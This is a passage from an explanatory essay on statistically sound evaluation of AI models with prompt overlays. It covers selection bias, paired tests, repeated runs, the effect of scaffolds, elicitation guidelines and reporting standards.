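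Trying many styles and reporting the best one creates a gain even if none of them works. Suppose 16 styles all leave a model's true accuracy at 50%, and a researcher tests each on 100 questions. Each score has a standard error of 5 points, so some styles will land above 50% and some below. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the expected maximum of 16 independent standard normal values as about 1.77. The best style should therefore score about

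50 + 1.77 × 5 = 58.8%

The unmarked picture has no such advantage, because nobody chose it for its score. On average, the researcher will measure a gain of 8.8 points when the true gain is zero.

In practice, the error is smaller because all the styles use the same questions. If the set happens to be easy, every score rises together, including the score for the unmarked picture. With a correlation of ρ between the errors of any two versions of the pictures, the false gain is

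1.77 × 5 × √(1 − ρ)

If one style is right and the other wrong on 10% of the questions, ρ is 0.8 and the false gain is about 4 points. If they differ on 25%, ρ is 0.5 and the false gain is 6.2 points. The more a model's answers change between styles, the larger the false gain from picking the style that happens to score highest.

Hu and Tang measured this effect in a setting where it builds up over many rounds. Small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions, and a program kept each new version that scored better on a fixed set of questions. With 16 questions in the set, the final version scored 13 to 20 points higher on them than on new questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. A person who draws axes, checks the score, thickens the lines and tries again is following much the same process by hand.

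The effect also appears in more ordinary prompt selection. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, tuned prompts for eleven open models on maths and law questions. When they chose the best prompt and scored it on the same questions, the result was on average 1 to 3 points above their reference value. Part of that gap arises because the reference averages over several good prompts instead of taking only the winner. Still, for maths prompts found by random search, using the winner's score to judge whether tuning beat the default led to the right conclusion in only 21 of 44 cases.

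The remedy is to choose the overlay on one set of questions and report its score on another. The second set is useful even though the model doesn't learn from the questions while someone is choosing a prompt. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that it keeps the luck that helped a prompt get chosen from counting towards its reported performance.

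In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) point out that keeping the questions secret doesn't remove this bias either, because it comes from sampling noise. They estimate that top scores on 14 public benchmarks are 0.09 to 3.86 points too high. As a check, they ranked models on half of a benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. The leader's original score was off by 2.4 points on average.

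If the second set of questions is too small, it removes the bias but makes the estimated gain noisy. Hu and Tang found that 64 fresh questions removed the average error in a loop's reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

*SOCO* (2026), a benchmark for matching object parts between pictures, chose its marker style using 233 questions from another dataset, so the choice couldn't inflate its own scores in this way. But it tested the styles on only one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and assumed that the best one, a red arrow, would suit the others. Because models reacted differently to the same styles in VPBench, using the red arrow for all of them could favour some models over others.

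### Twelve answers fixed and five broken

Suppose a researcher has avoided these problems and tests one overlay, chosen in advance, on 100 new questions. With the overlay, the model correctly answers 12 questions it got wrong on the plain picture and misses 5 it got right, so accuracy rises by 7 percentage points.

The other 83 questions came out the same both times, so they give no information about which version is better. If the overlay made no real difference, each of the 17 changed answers would be equally likely to improve or get worse, and the probability of 12 or more improving would be 0.072. Counting equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles this, giving an exact two-sided p of about 0.14. That is above the conventional threshold of 0.05, so this gain could easily be chance.

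This is the exact version of McNemar's test. It shows why the number of broken answers matters as well as the gain:

| Fixed | Broken | Gain (points) | Exact two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 7 | 0.016 |
| 12 | 5 | 7 | 0.14 |
| 30 | 23 | 7 | 0.41 |

All three overlays would produce the same headline result. The first probably helps, but the third changes more than half of the answers and may do little except change them at random. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a paper reports only the two averages.

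The same goes for the square marker on BLINK. If it made 11 of InternVL3-8B's correct answers wrong and corrected none, p would be 0.001. If it made 21 wrong and corrected 10, p would be 0.07. Either way, the researchers picked this example because it was striking, so the true effect is probably somewhat smaller.

It is also worth reading the broken answers one by one. Five failures spread over different kinds of question may be noise, but if the drawn axis crosses the object in question in all five, the overlay is at fault. An average can hide this kind of problem. For example, supplying room geometry raised GPT-5's overall score but made its estimates of object size worse.

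Ignoring the pairing wastes information. In the example, the standard error of the 7-point gain is √((0.17 − 0.07²) / 100), or about 4.1 points, which gives a 95% range of roughly −1 to +15. Treating the 50% and 57% accuracies as separate samples would widen the range to about −7 to +21.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for how many questions a comparison needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of δ at the 5% level, with one answer per question, it becomes

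n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (q − δ²) / δ²

If an overlay changes the outcome on 17% of questions, detecting a 7-point gain takes about 265 questions, and detecting a 3-point gain takes about 1,475. Tests of overlays on a few dozen pictures, or on 20 scenes as in *3DAxisPrompt*, can therefore detect only very large effects.

The usual error bars are also a little too narrow on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests with known true accuracies and found that standard 95% intervals for 100-question tests contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The problem is obvious at extreme scores, such as 20 out of 20, where the standard formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, runs from about 84% to 100%.

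### Repeating runs without inventing questions

Some of the 17 changed answers might have changed even without the overlay. When a model's confidence in an answer is low, it may get the question right on one run and wrong on the next, with the same picture. Repeating each question several times with and without the overlay, and averaging the results for each condition, removes much of this noise.

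Miller calculates how much repeating questions helps in a simple case where the model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Asking each question twice cuts the variance of the score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

Averaging repeated answers helps most in a paired comparison. Wang's example is HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems. If the comparison is unpaired and each model answers once, two typical models must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang also found that once the questions are paired, noise from the model's answers is typically larger than noise from the choice of questions.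 An overlay test compares a model with itself, so it should benefit at least as much from averaging.

Repeats don't count as new questions, though. A researcher who asks 50 questions 20 times each has 1,000 answers, but if those 50 questions happen to suit the overlay, repeating them won't correct for that. Questions about the same room have a milder version of this problem, because if the drawn axes are misleading in that room, they may worsen the answers to every question about it.

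The standard solution is to treat each group of related answers as one unit when calculating the standard error. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that this tripled the standard error. For an overlay test, the group would usually be the scene, so the bootstrap would resample whole scenes, each with all its questions, styles and repeated runs.

### Reporting a range instead of one style

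Language researchers faced the same problem with the layout of text prompts before it came up with drawn marks. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed details such as capital letters, colons, spacing and the numbering of options, while keeping the words and examples the same. They called their method FormatSpread. It reports a range across formats instead of a single score:

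spread = accuracy with the best format − accuracy with the worst format

Testing every format on every question takes many model calls, so FormatSpread uses half of its budget to search for the best format and half to search for the worst. After each small batch of questions, it tends to test the formats that look most promising on more questions.

In 53 tasks, the median spread across ten random formats per task was 7.5 points. The largest spread for LLaMA-2-13B was 76 points. The problem persisted with larger models, more worked examples in the prompt, and training to follow instructions. Formats that suited one model often didn't suit another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the much larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points with one format, a different format gave the other model a lead of at least 2 points 14% of the time.

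The spread is partly due to chance, because it compares the highest-scoring format with the lowest. Ten equally good formats, each tested on 1,000 questions at 50% accuracy, would show a spread of about 4.9 points if their errors were independent, and less if they were correlated. So a median spread of 7.5 points probably overstates the typical effect of format, though noise can't explain a spread of 76 points. The spread also tends to grow as researchers try more formats, so it is hard to compare across studies.

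These were models from 2022 and 2023, and the problem is worse on some tasks than on others. *TREAT* (2025), which averages the scores of code models over several prompts, found that performance on code translation and code reasoning was relatively stable.

The most useful measure of a drawn overlay is its gain in each style, not its score. If the question needs marked points, as in the relative depth task, the plain version should have the same points in the same style, so that only the overlay differs. The researcher can report the average gain, the smallest gain and the number of styles in which the overlay lowered the score. An average gain of 6 points could come from gains between 4 and 8 in every style, or from a gain of 30 in one style and nothing in four others. An overlay with the second pattern might still be useful to someone who can choose the style, but its gain depends on that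 choice.

More questions can't make up for testing only one style. Suppose the true gain varies between styles with a standard deviation of 3 points. With one style and 1,000 questions, the uncertainty about the gain from this kind of overlay is about 3.3 points, and almost all of it comes from the style. With nine styles, it falls to about 1.6. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found a similar problem in two applications where one language model graded text. Ignoring variation from sources such as prompt wording and the choice of grader made standard errors 53 to 70% too small.

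The styles should differ in several ways. *Flat-Pack Bench* (2026), a test on videos of furniture assembly, varied the colours, the type of mark and the size of the text separately, and compared random colours with high-contrast ones over three runs. Tests of axes could vary the colour and thickness of the lines, the size of the numerals and which side of the axis they are on. Each version has to remain readable, which can be checked by asking the model to read out the numerals before the test. This would have caught the small-text problem in VPBench if illegible labels were the cause.

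### A test that could show a stable gain

Suppose someone wants to know whether numbered axes help a model judge which of two objects in a room is nearer to a third. This question needs no coordinate frame, so the model can attempt it on the plain picture. A test along these lines would be hard to pass by luck:

1. Divide the rooms, not just the questions, into two sets. Use the first to choose the overlay, with as many attempts as the researcher likes, and then stop changing it.
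2. Before looking at the second set, write down the harmless style changes to try and the smallest gain that would count as surviving them.
3. Ask every question in the second set several times with the plain picture and with each style of the overlay. Keep the image size, file format and model settings the same, and include a placebo overlay.
4. Report how many questions got better and how many got worse, along with the average gain and the smallest gain in any style. Calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole rooms.
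5. Repeat the test on other models and give the results for each one separately.

The second step matters because a lack of significant differences between styles doesn't show that they work equally well. A small test would rarely find a difference even if there was one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* addresses this by fixing equivalence bounds in advance, which are limits on how large a difference can be and still count as negligible. A researcher might require every style to keep a gain of at least 3 points. A 6-point gain in blue would then pass if its range was 4 to 8, but would be inconclusive if its range was −1 to 13.

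A gain is stable for a model if it holds up on new rooms, repeated runs and different styles, even if another model gains nothing from the same axes. In VPBench, changing the colour from red to blue lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's correspondence score by 4 points but barely changed Llama 4 Scout's, so an average of the two effects would misrepresent both models.

If the aim is to compare models, the search for a good style should be equally thorough for each. One way is to try the same list of styles on every model, use the same number of questions to pick the best style for each, and then score each model with its chosen style on the second set. Another is to average each model's score over all the styles. Either is better than testing every model with the style that worked best for the first one tried.

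VPBench also recommends that benchmark creators publish the clean images together with the coordinates of the marks. Other researchers can then redraw the marks in a new style, which they can't easily do when the marks are already part of the picture.

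## From a prompted score to a claim about capability

Suppose a model estimates how far a chair is from a bed in photographs of 100 rooms. Its estimate is within 20% of the true distance in 38 of the plain photographs, and in 61 after someone draws a numbered metric grid on the floor. People could use this result to support any of four claims, each stronger than the last.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
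|---|---|
| The model scored higher with this grid on these photographs | An accurate record of both scores, the model version, the prompt and the grid |
| It can estimate such distances with such a grid | A stable gain, as described in the previous section |
| It can estimate such distances unaided | Good answers without facts that someone else measured, well above its score without the picture |
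| It understands 3D space | Success on many kinds of spatial task, with answers that are consistent with each other |

Testing more photographs with a grid can extend a claim about 100 photographs to similar rooms, but it can't show what the model does unaided. If the grid comes from a laser scan, testing another thousand rooms still measures what the model does with that scan's help. The researcher has to change the help, for example by letting the model draw its own grid. The 38 correct answers on the plain photographs are more direct evidence of unaided ability than the 61 with the grid, although the model may have got some of the 38 by guessing a typical distance between a chair and a bed.

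"Unaided" still allows the prompt to set conventions, such as the unit of the answer, but not to supply facts about the room.

No single score can show that a model understands 3D space. One useful check is whether its answers could all be true of the same room. If it puts the chair 2 m from the bed, the bed 1 m from the lamp and the chair 4 m from the lamp, the answers can't all be right, because the route from the chair to the lamp via the bed is only 3 m. This check doesn't require the real distances. Another check is to ask the same questions about a photo taken from the opposite side of the room, where the distances should stay the same but left and right can swap. Even if a model passes many such checks, listing the tasks it can do is more informative than saying it "understands" 3D space.

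### A published claim

*VeriWorld* reports that explicit task information "often exposes reasoning competence that the visual condition does not reveal". In one of its examples, the cube-folding task, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 60% of the time with pictures and every time with coordinates.

This is good evidence that Gemini can fold these cubes when given the coordinates. The word "often" matters, though, because the same model mostly failed to roll a ball over a curved surface even when given the facts.

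"Exposes" implies that Gemini already had the competence. Nobody trained Gemini between the two conditions, so it could already plan folds from coordinates when it was failing with pictures. The claim is therefore right if "reasoning competence" means planning from known positions, but wrong if it means folding a cube by sight. *VeriWorld* explains that what the comparison shows depends on whether the added facts identify objects, describe the current state or provide the geometry.

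A maze task in the same benchmark is a clearer case of a test that understated an ability. Gemini had to find its way through 30 mazes using first-person views and a log of its positions. It solved 17 when it could make only one move per reply and 28 when it could make three to six, with the same limit on total moves. The exact test from the previous section gives a p-value below 0.01 regardless of which mazes Gemini solved in each format. The multi-move format gave no extra information about the maze, so the lower score reflected the one-move format as well as Gemini's ability to navigate.

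### Finding an ability or measuring the tuning

One argument for trusting the higher score is that a plain prompt is also a choice. A prompt that asks for coordinates without specifying an origin isn't a neutral test of spatial ability. Models also fail plain tests for reasons that have little to do with space, such as labels too small to read. If someone fixes such a problem and the model then answers hundreds of new questions correctly, those answers can't have come from the clearer prompt.

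This argument is strong when the change is the same for every question. Choosing the best of 16 marker styles conveys at most four bits, because 2⁴ = 16. The answers to 100 new yes-or-no questions can take up to 100 bits to specify, so the choice of style can't contain them. The style could still push the model towards the more common answer, but showing the model the marks on a grey background would reveal that.

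The case against treating a prompted score as evidence of capability is strongest when the help changes from question to question. If one prompt makes a model always answer "yes" and another makes it always answer "no", a researcher who picks the better prompt for each question will get a score of 100% from a model that never looks at the picture. So the best score over all setups is a lower bound on ability only if each setup stays the same for the whole test. A program that draws metric axes follows one rule, but it adds new measurements to every picture, so the four-bit limit doesn't apply to it.

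If a specialist spent two weeks adjusting the axes to find a good prompt, with the correct answers at hand, the score partly reflects that work. Someone with one photograph and one attempt may not get the same result.

Both sides can be right about the same score, because a model may have a real ability that appears only after an expert prepares the input. Whether that ability should count depends on what the score is used for.

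### Risk, deployment and ranking

A risk assessment needs to estimate the best performance that a capable and determined person could get from the model, so it can use the best overlay anyone has found and count a success in any of several attempts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight AI developers report about elicitation. It mentions pass@5 results, where the model passes if at least one of five attempts succeeds, in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If each independent attempt has a 30% chance of success, pass@5 is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%.

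Giving the model information isn't a flaw in a risk assessment if the people who might misuse the model could supply the same information. For example, someone with a laser scanner can draw metric axes on an image.

A company deciding whether to deploy a model needs to know the model's usual performance, which in this example is 30%, unless it can easily tell which attempt succeeded. The product must also be able to draw the overlay. A warehouse robot with a depth camera can put metric axes on every image, but a phone app that receives ordinary photographs may not be able to. Even then, a benchmark score may overstate how useful the model is. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the code changes it examined from recent AI agents, all of which had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark.

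Ranking models requires equal effort to elicit each one's capability. Starace notes that in its study of the length of tasks AI systems can complete, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models and did less for the others. That is reasonable for estimating a lower bound for each model, but it makes comparisons between them less reliable.

### The same models with three scaffolds

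Starace's own experiment shows how much the choice of scaffold can matter. It used GAIA, a set of general-assistant questions that require web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. Five models attempted each of 53 easier and 86 harder questions three times, with reasoning mode off.

The simplest scaffold, ReAct, has the model alternate between planning and acting. Planner-Actor-Rater gives the model three roles, one of which reviews progress. Planner-then-executor makes it write a complete plan before it can use tools. The table shows the percentage-point gap between each model's best and worst scaffold on the harder questions. A software fault spoiled some of the Claude runs, so there are two versions.

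| Model | Spoiled runs counted as wrong | Spoiled runs left out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 6 |

Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. The Claude models fit this prediction on the easier questions when the spoiled runs were left out, with the gap falling from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. But Opus had the largest gap on the harder questions.

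GPT-5.5's 6-point gap may be only noise. If three scaffolds were equally good and their scores had independent standard errors of 3 points, the highest and lowest scores would still differ by about 5 points on average.

Opus scored 84% with Planner-Actor-Rater and 56% with ReAct, a gap too large to explain that way. But the scaffolds may not be responsible for all of it, because ReAct had a different web tool and no text editor. The fault also occurred when the models fetched web pages, and mostly affected the two more structured scaffolds. If questions that needed those pages were harder than average, leaving out the spoiled runs makes these scaffolds look better than they are.

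The scaffold changes which of two models scores higher. With planner-then-executor, Gemini scored 86.0% on the harder questions and GPT-5.5 82.2%. With ReAct, the reported differences between scaffolds imply about 69% for Gemini and 76% for GPT-5.5. Neither lead is large for a test of 86 questions, but someone who saw only one of these comparisons could easily pick the wrong model for their own setup. Comparing one model's score with drawn axes to another's score without them is no more reliable.

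### What evaluators should disclose

METR (2024) published example guidelines for elicitation that sort failures by how easy they are to fix:

- A spurious failure has little to do with the model's underlying ability and has a simple fix that works for nearly all tasks. An illegible label is probably one. METR also includes ambiguous instructions, which would cover a request for coordinates without an origin.
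- A real failure has no obvious fix, such as misjudging depth in a clear picture.
- A trade-off has an easy fix that may cause problems elsewhere. Large numbers that help when a scene has nine similar boxes but get in the way when it has one would fit here.

Evaluators first work on a set of development tasks. They then run the test tasks, where they may fix spurious failures and try again, or count them as successes. They may not fix or recount real failures. Counting a spurious failure as a success makes sense in a risk assessment, because a determined user would fix the problem. It would be misleading in a deployment decision if ordinary users will run into the same problem.

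METR asks evaluators to read every test run that fell short of the best possible score and explain why it failed. It also asks them to list warning signs, such as a much higher score on the development tasks, and to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team later tries to beat their score. METR describes these recommendations as informed guesses because it had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way.

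The guidelines also say that evaluators shouldn't lower a score by choosing which runs to exclude or repeat, because a developer might want its model to look less capable. Researchers promoting an overlay instead have an incentive to make results on the plain picture look worse, so they should look for spurious failures as carefully in the plain condition as in the marked one.

Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models that pose systemic risks, not ordinary research papers, but its disclosure rules would suit overlay experiments well. Signatories agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation that at least matches what relevant misusers could do and how the company expects people to use the model. They must tell the EU's AI Office how they ran and scored each relevant test, how they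 elicited the model's abilities, and how scores compare across model versions and test settings. They must also provide at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each test. In an overlay experiment, five random marked images would often be enough to show whether the marks give away the answer.

These rules still leave companies a lot of discretion. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that biological risk evaluations are hard to compare because companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that companies don't have to disclose choices such as when to stop testing. The Code does ask them to keep track of key decisions in case the AI Office wants to see them. Researchers who test overlays could disclose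 similar choices by stating how many designs they tried and why they stopped.

### Declaring an ability absent too soon

Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake and conclude that a model lacks an ability because one prompt failed. GPT-4o failed all ten attempts at *VeriWorld*'s beacon task with the original instructions. This implies, with 95% confidence, that its true success rate was below about 26%, but only with those instructions. With the changed instructions described earlier, it succeeded in six of ten attempts.

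Testing an old model can lead to the same mistake. Starace cites an audit of 4,766 evaluation papers that found a median gap of 10.85 points between the models tested and the best ones available. The September 2026 version of that audit, *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), covers 18,574 papers, including 4,766 whose full text could be analysed. It reports a median gap of 10.45 points, based on 12,668 papers. Starace may have used an earlier version.

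The points come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score and sets GPT-5 at 150. A gap of 10.45 points is about a third larger than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers with usable full text say when the researchers ran their tests. For the others, Gringras and Salahshoor assume testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming a full year lowers the median to 3.83, and assuming no delay raises it to 14.84. Among 746 papers that state a date, the median is 3.52, though researchers who report dates may also be more careful about which models they test. The typical paper seems to test a model behind the best available, but perhaps not by a whole generation.

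Medical research shows a similar pattern. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) measures how long the newest model named in a study had been out when the study was published. The average rose from about 4 months at the start of 2023 to about 18 months by mid-2026.

Testing an old model is less of a problem if the paper limits its conclusions to that model. But Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about AI in general. Of 524 papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% report whether it was turned on, and only 36 of all 3,052 papers report every relevant setting. Readers can therefore mistake a failure by GPT-4o mini, tested without reasoning or tools, for evidence that AI in general can't do the task.

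The audit doesn't show that these conclusions are wrong, since a newer model might fail as well. It also doesn't show that the models in papers with negative conclusions were further behind than those in papers with positive ones (the difference was −0.29 points, with a 95% range of −0.79 to +0.20).

The same caution applies to the finding that drawn axes didn't help twelve open models with questions about blocks. To make a stronger claim that models lack the ability, researchers would need to fix any spurious failures, test current models with several overlays, and ideally try to train a model on similar tasks. Even then, it would be more accurate to say that they found no overlay that helped than that overlays can't help.

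### An accurate results statement

METR (2026) is a good example of careful wording. It reports that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% success rate on tasks that take people about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. It also warns that the time figure doesn't measure how long the model can work independently.

A statement about an overlay can be just as specific. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that the most important details, including the exact model version and whether reasoning was on, take about 500 characters. An overlay needs somewhat more, as in this example with invented figures:

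> In November 2026, we tested Model X (version 2.1, high reasoning, no tools) on 400 questions about which of two objects in a room is nearer to a third. The questions covered 80 rooms. We had chosen the overlay, a numbered floor grid, from 14 designs using 40 other rooms. We asked each question three times and scored the majority answer. Accuracy was 61% with plain photographs and 70% with the grid, a gain of 9 points (95% interval 3 to 15, resampling whole rooms). The grid corrected 62 wrong answers and made 26 correct answers wrong. The gain ranged from 6 to 11 points across six line styles. Accuracy was 62% when the grid's numbers were shuffled and 52% without any image. We positioned the grid using a laser scan, so the gain shows that Model X can use measurements we supplied. We did not test whether it could draw such a grid itself, and we tested no other models.
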